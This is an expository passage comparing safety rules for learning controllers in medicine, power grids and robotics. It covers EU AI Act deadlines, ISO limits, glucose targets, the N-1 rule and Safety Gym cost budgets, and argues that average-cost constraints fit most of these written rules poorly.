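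The safety equipment also has to be reliable. By default, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required safety functions such as the protective stop to have a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour, or less than one failure in about 114 years of continuous operation. No learning algorithm could establish such a low rate by trial and error. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the components and the way they back each other up.

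### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds common duties for "high-risk" systems in all three fields, but most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the necessary technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published by then, and the rest were still in development.

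| Field | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Medical devices | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Electricity supply | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Robots and other machinery | Equivalent duties to be added to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's treatment of medical devices may change. LexisNexis's *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a December 2025 proposal to move them into the part of the Act that now covers machinery, where most of the Act's requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The proposal is part of a wider reform of the device rules. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a committee of the European Parliament has since amended the reform but largely kept it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* confirms that, for now,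 medical devices are among the products with the 2028 deadline.

For electricity, it is hard to decide which programs the Act covers. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* quotes the relevant category, which includes only safety components in the management and operation of the supply. The 2026 amendment defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Under the amendment, optimising performance is not in itself a safety function. A program that schedules batteries to save money therefore seems to fall outside the category, unless its failure could endanger people or property.

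McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway", since a system must be intended for use as a safety component to count as high-risk. If the final guidelines keep this approach, a safety filter could be high-risk while the policy it corrects is not. An operator who added a filter might then take on duties that an operator running the same policy without one would avoid. This would give operators a reason not to add filters, though the part of the definition about dangerous failures may prevent this outcome.

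Where the duties do apply, they do not specify how much risk is acceptable, and neither does ISO 14971. The text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, be "judged to be acceptable". Designers must first eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original proposal unworkable and argued for adding reasonableness and a cost-benefit comparison, but the final text's sentence on acceptability mentions neither.

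The transition rules are also unclear about programs that learn. A system already on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Retraining a policy on new data changes its decisions without anyone redesigning the product, and whether this counts as a significant change could determine how many existing controllers ever come under the Act.

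### The rules as constraints

One rule from each field can be written in the notation of the earlier sections. For the glucose target, let cₜ be 1 if a reading is below 54 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. Over T readings, each patient should satisfy:

(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}) / T < 0.01

This is an average constraint without the expectation E, so it applies to each patient separately, and one patient's good control cannot make up for another's lows. A second constraint covers milder lows by replacing 54 with 70 and 0.01 with 0.04.

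The N-1 rule is an instantaneous constraint that must hold for a whole list of failures K:

h(sₜ, aₜ, k) ≤ 0 for every t and every single failure k in K

Here h is positive if losing component k would push any remaining component beyond its limits. This resembles robust training, except that the possibilities come from a list of real components rather than a guess about how wrong the model might be.

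The limit for a robot pressing on someone's chest is also instantaneous, and simpler:

Fₜ ≤ 140 newtons for every t

None of these is the standard CMDP constraint, which limits an expected total. Of all the rules above, only the planning targets for shortages have that form, limiting the expected number of days or hours with a shortage per year. Those targets guide investment in power stations, while most of the research applies limits on expected totals to controllers that act every few seconds or hours.

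The rules also differ in which part of the risk they limit:

| Rule | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose targets | Share of time below two levels | Depth of the worst low |
| EN 50160 | Share of time at low voltage, and the lowest voltage | Abnormal conditions such as storms |
| N-1 | Consequences of any single failure | Most simultaneous failures |
| One day in ten years | Expected number of days with a shortage | Size and length of each shortage |
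| Robot contact limits | Force and pressure of each contact | Number of contacts |

A robot that meets the contact limits could bump into a worker a hundred times a day without injuring anyone, although that would be intolerable for other reasons. Because the rule keeps each contact mild, it doesn't need to limit how often contact happens. Electricity planners instead limit how often shortages happen but not how severe they are, so a rare shortage can still be severe, as it was in Texas.

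### A robot's cost budget applied to patients

Su and colleagues note that robotics researchers often instead use cumulative constraints, which limit expected totals. The best-known example is Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. A simulated robot has to reach a goal or push a box without entering hazardous areas or hitting fragile objects. Each step with a violation adds 1 to the episode's cost. An episode has 1,000 steps, and in the original experiments the algorithms had to keep the expected cost of an episode at 25 or less.

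The robot may therefore be in an unsafe state 2.5 per cent of the time. A budget above zero makes sense for comparing algorithms, and Gu and colleagues warn that a bound of zero can lead to very poor reward. Medical researchers use the same algorithms, so it is useful to see what a budget of 25 would mean for patients, although no one has proposed it for them.

| One unit of cost | What 1,000 steps cover | What a budget of 25 allows | Comparison |
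|---|---|---|---|
| A five-minute reading below 70 mg/dL | About 3.5 days | About 2 hours | Glucose target: under 3 hours 20 minutes |
| A five-minute reading below 54 mg/dL | About 3.5 days | About 2 hours | Glucose target: under 50 minutes |
| A four-hourly sepsis decision that breaks a rule | About 56 patients, treated for three days each | 25 such decisions | Depends on the rule |

The robot's budget is stricter than the medical target for mild lows but allows two and a half times as much as the target for serious ones. Whether the budget is too cautious or too generous therefore depends on what the designer counts as a violation, so it doesn't have a fixed meaning when carried over from one task to another.

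Limiting the expected cost makes the problem worse because the limit applies to the average across patients, while the glucose targets apply to each patient. If 39 patients out of 40 had no lows, the fortieth could spend all three and a half days below 54 mg/dL and the group would still meet the limit.

In the sepsis example, the budget allows 25 violations among 56 patients, or nearly one for every two. The sepsis study described earlier, in which a multiplier enforced rules based on treatment guidelines, allowed violations in 10 per cent of decisions, four times as many. Guidelines have legitimate exceptions, so a generous budget can be reasonable. The same budget would be disastrous if the rule were never to give a drug to a patient who is allergic to it.

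*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods in Robotics* (2025) compares published results from OmniSafe, a software framework for safe reinforcement learning, and concludes that constrained optimisation is the best at improving performance while ensuring safety. In such benchmarks, "safe" generally means that the average cost is within the budget. A method can therefore score very well and still be unsuitable for all the written rules above except the planning targets.

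### Four supposed differences between the fields

Stopping a robot does not always make it safe, although people often argue that robotics can tolerate more risk than medicine because a robot can usually stop when something goes wrong. An arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop safely, but if it has trapped someone's hand against a table, it has to move away to release it. A humanoid robot that loses power falls over. A drone that cuts its motors 20 metres up hits the ground at about 20 metres a second, carrying about 300 joules of energy if it weighs 1.5 kilograms. For one category of drone that may fly over people, US rules require any injury from an impact to be less severe than one caused by a rigid object transferring about 15 joules.

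Whether stopping is safe depends on the task in the other fields too. A heat pump can switch off for an hour without harm, but a generator that shuts down during a shortage may cause a blackout. The important questions are whether the controller can always reach a state that is safe without further action, and how long that state stays safe.

Doing nothing can be dangerous in both medicine and power systems, although the problem is usually presented as particular to medicine. Withholding vasopressors from a patient with sepsis is plainly a decision with consequences. But some insulin pumps suspend delivery automatically when glucose is low, in some models for up to two hours, and this is one of their most useful safety features. The suspension works because the effects of missing insulin build up slowly. It cannot go on indefinitely, since a person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin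 will become dangerously ill, often within a day. On a grid, an operator who hesitates to disconnect some customers may lose the supply to all of them.

This contrast partly holds. A patient is usually in danger before the program does anything, so the fair comparison is with other treatment rather than with zero risk. A sepsis policy under which one patient in ten dies could be a great success if one in seven would die otherwise. Comparison with another factory would not justify a robot that killed one worker in ten, because the workers were healthy when they arrived and the robot created the danger.

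Robots also seem different because researchers can accept crashes during training. The laboratory pays for the damaged equipment and learns from the accident. This fits the finding that 148 of the 178 dangers in the literature threatened mainly the agent. When a treatment program makes a mistake, the harm falls on the patient. Zhao says healthcare favors offline learning because unsafe exploration is unacceptable.

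Letting a robot crash is no longer acceptable when someone is standing next to it. Medicine does allow trial and error where mistakes are harmless. Zhao describes HeartSteps, a project that helped establish trials in which a phone app repeatedly randomizes whether to send a person a suggestion, such as to take a walk. He notes that randomizing this rapidly would be unethical for a high-risk treatment. Energy researchers have similar options, such as pilots in low-risk buildings and tests on physical copies of household equipment. In each field, exploration is acceptable when the possible harm is small or falls only on property whose owner has agreed to the risk.

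The last supposed difference between the fields, that failures spread through a grid, is a difference between tasks within energy management. In August 2003, a series of line failures that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. In room temperature control, which is also an energy application, a room that gets too hot affects only the people in it.

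A heating program that is harmless in one room can cause problems when many homes use it. If the same program runs in 100,000 homes and responds to a fall in the electricity price by switching on a 3-kilowatt heat pump in each, demand jumps by 300 megawatts at once. Medical harm rarely spreads from patient to patient like this, but a faulty software update can reach every patient who uses a device. Suppose 10,000 people each have an independent one-in-1,000 risk of a serious injury this year. About ten will be injured, and the number will almost certainly be below 25. Now suppose instead that there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a shared fault that injures all of them. The expected number of injuries is still ten, so a limit on that number treats the two cases as equal, even though the shared fault would injure a thousand times as many people.

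### Differences between fields and between tasks

Most of these differences are therefore between tasks. The table compares seven of them.

| Task | Is there a safe way to stop? | Can people recover from the harm? | Can a failure affect many people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing messages in a health app | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Insulin pump | For a few hours | Usually, if someone notices early | Through a shared fault |
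| Vasopressors in sepsis | No | Often not | Through a shared fault |
| Heating a room | For hours | Yes | If many homes act together |
| Grid frequency control | No | Power returns, but some injuries are permanent | Yes |
| Fenced robot arm | Usually | Yes, the damage is to equipment | No |
| Drone over a crowd | No | Often not | A few people at a time |

Vasopressor dosing is more like frequency control than like messaging in a health app. In both dosing and frequency control, the patient or power network is already close to failure, stopping makes things worse, and a mistake may be permanent. The fenced robot and the heated room also have similar risks, and a cumulative limit with a modest budget is reasonable for both.

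The fields themselves seem to differ in three ways. First, doctors compare the risk of a treatment with the risk of the disease, so they can accept rates of harm that would be unacceptable in a factory or on a power grid. But when people are healthy, as in screening, doctors expect the risk to be very small.

The fields also differ in whether one person may be harmed to benefit another. Emergency rules allow a grid operator to cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest. A doctor may not harm one patient to help another, and normally needs a patient's consent even for a risk taken in that patient's own interest. Medicine comes closest to the grid when it rations something, such as intensive care beds, but rationing withholds a benefit from a patient without using that patient for someone else's sake. The ban on harming one patient for another is a strong reason for a treatment policy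 to apply limits to each patient instead of to the average. Workers beside a robot are in a weaker position than patients because much of the gain goes to their employer, which may be why the limits that protect them start at the onset of pain.

The fields also differ in their laws and in who decides what risk is acceptable. Grid operators and robot makers can look up many of their limits, which are given in megawatts or newtons. The maker of a medical device has to propose its own criteria and persuade a regulator that they are right. A researcher who sets a bound on constraint cost when training a treatment policy is making the same kind of proposal, usually without saying so, and should explain the choice.
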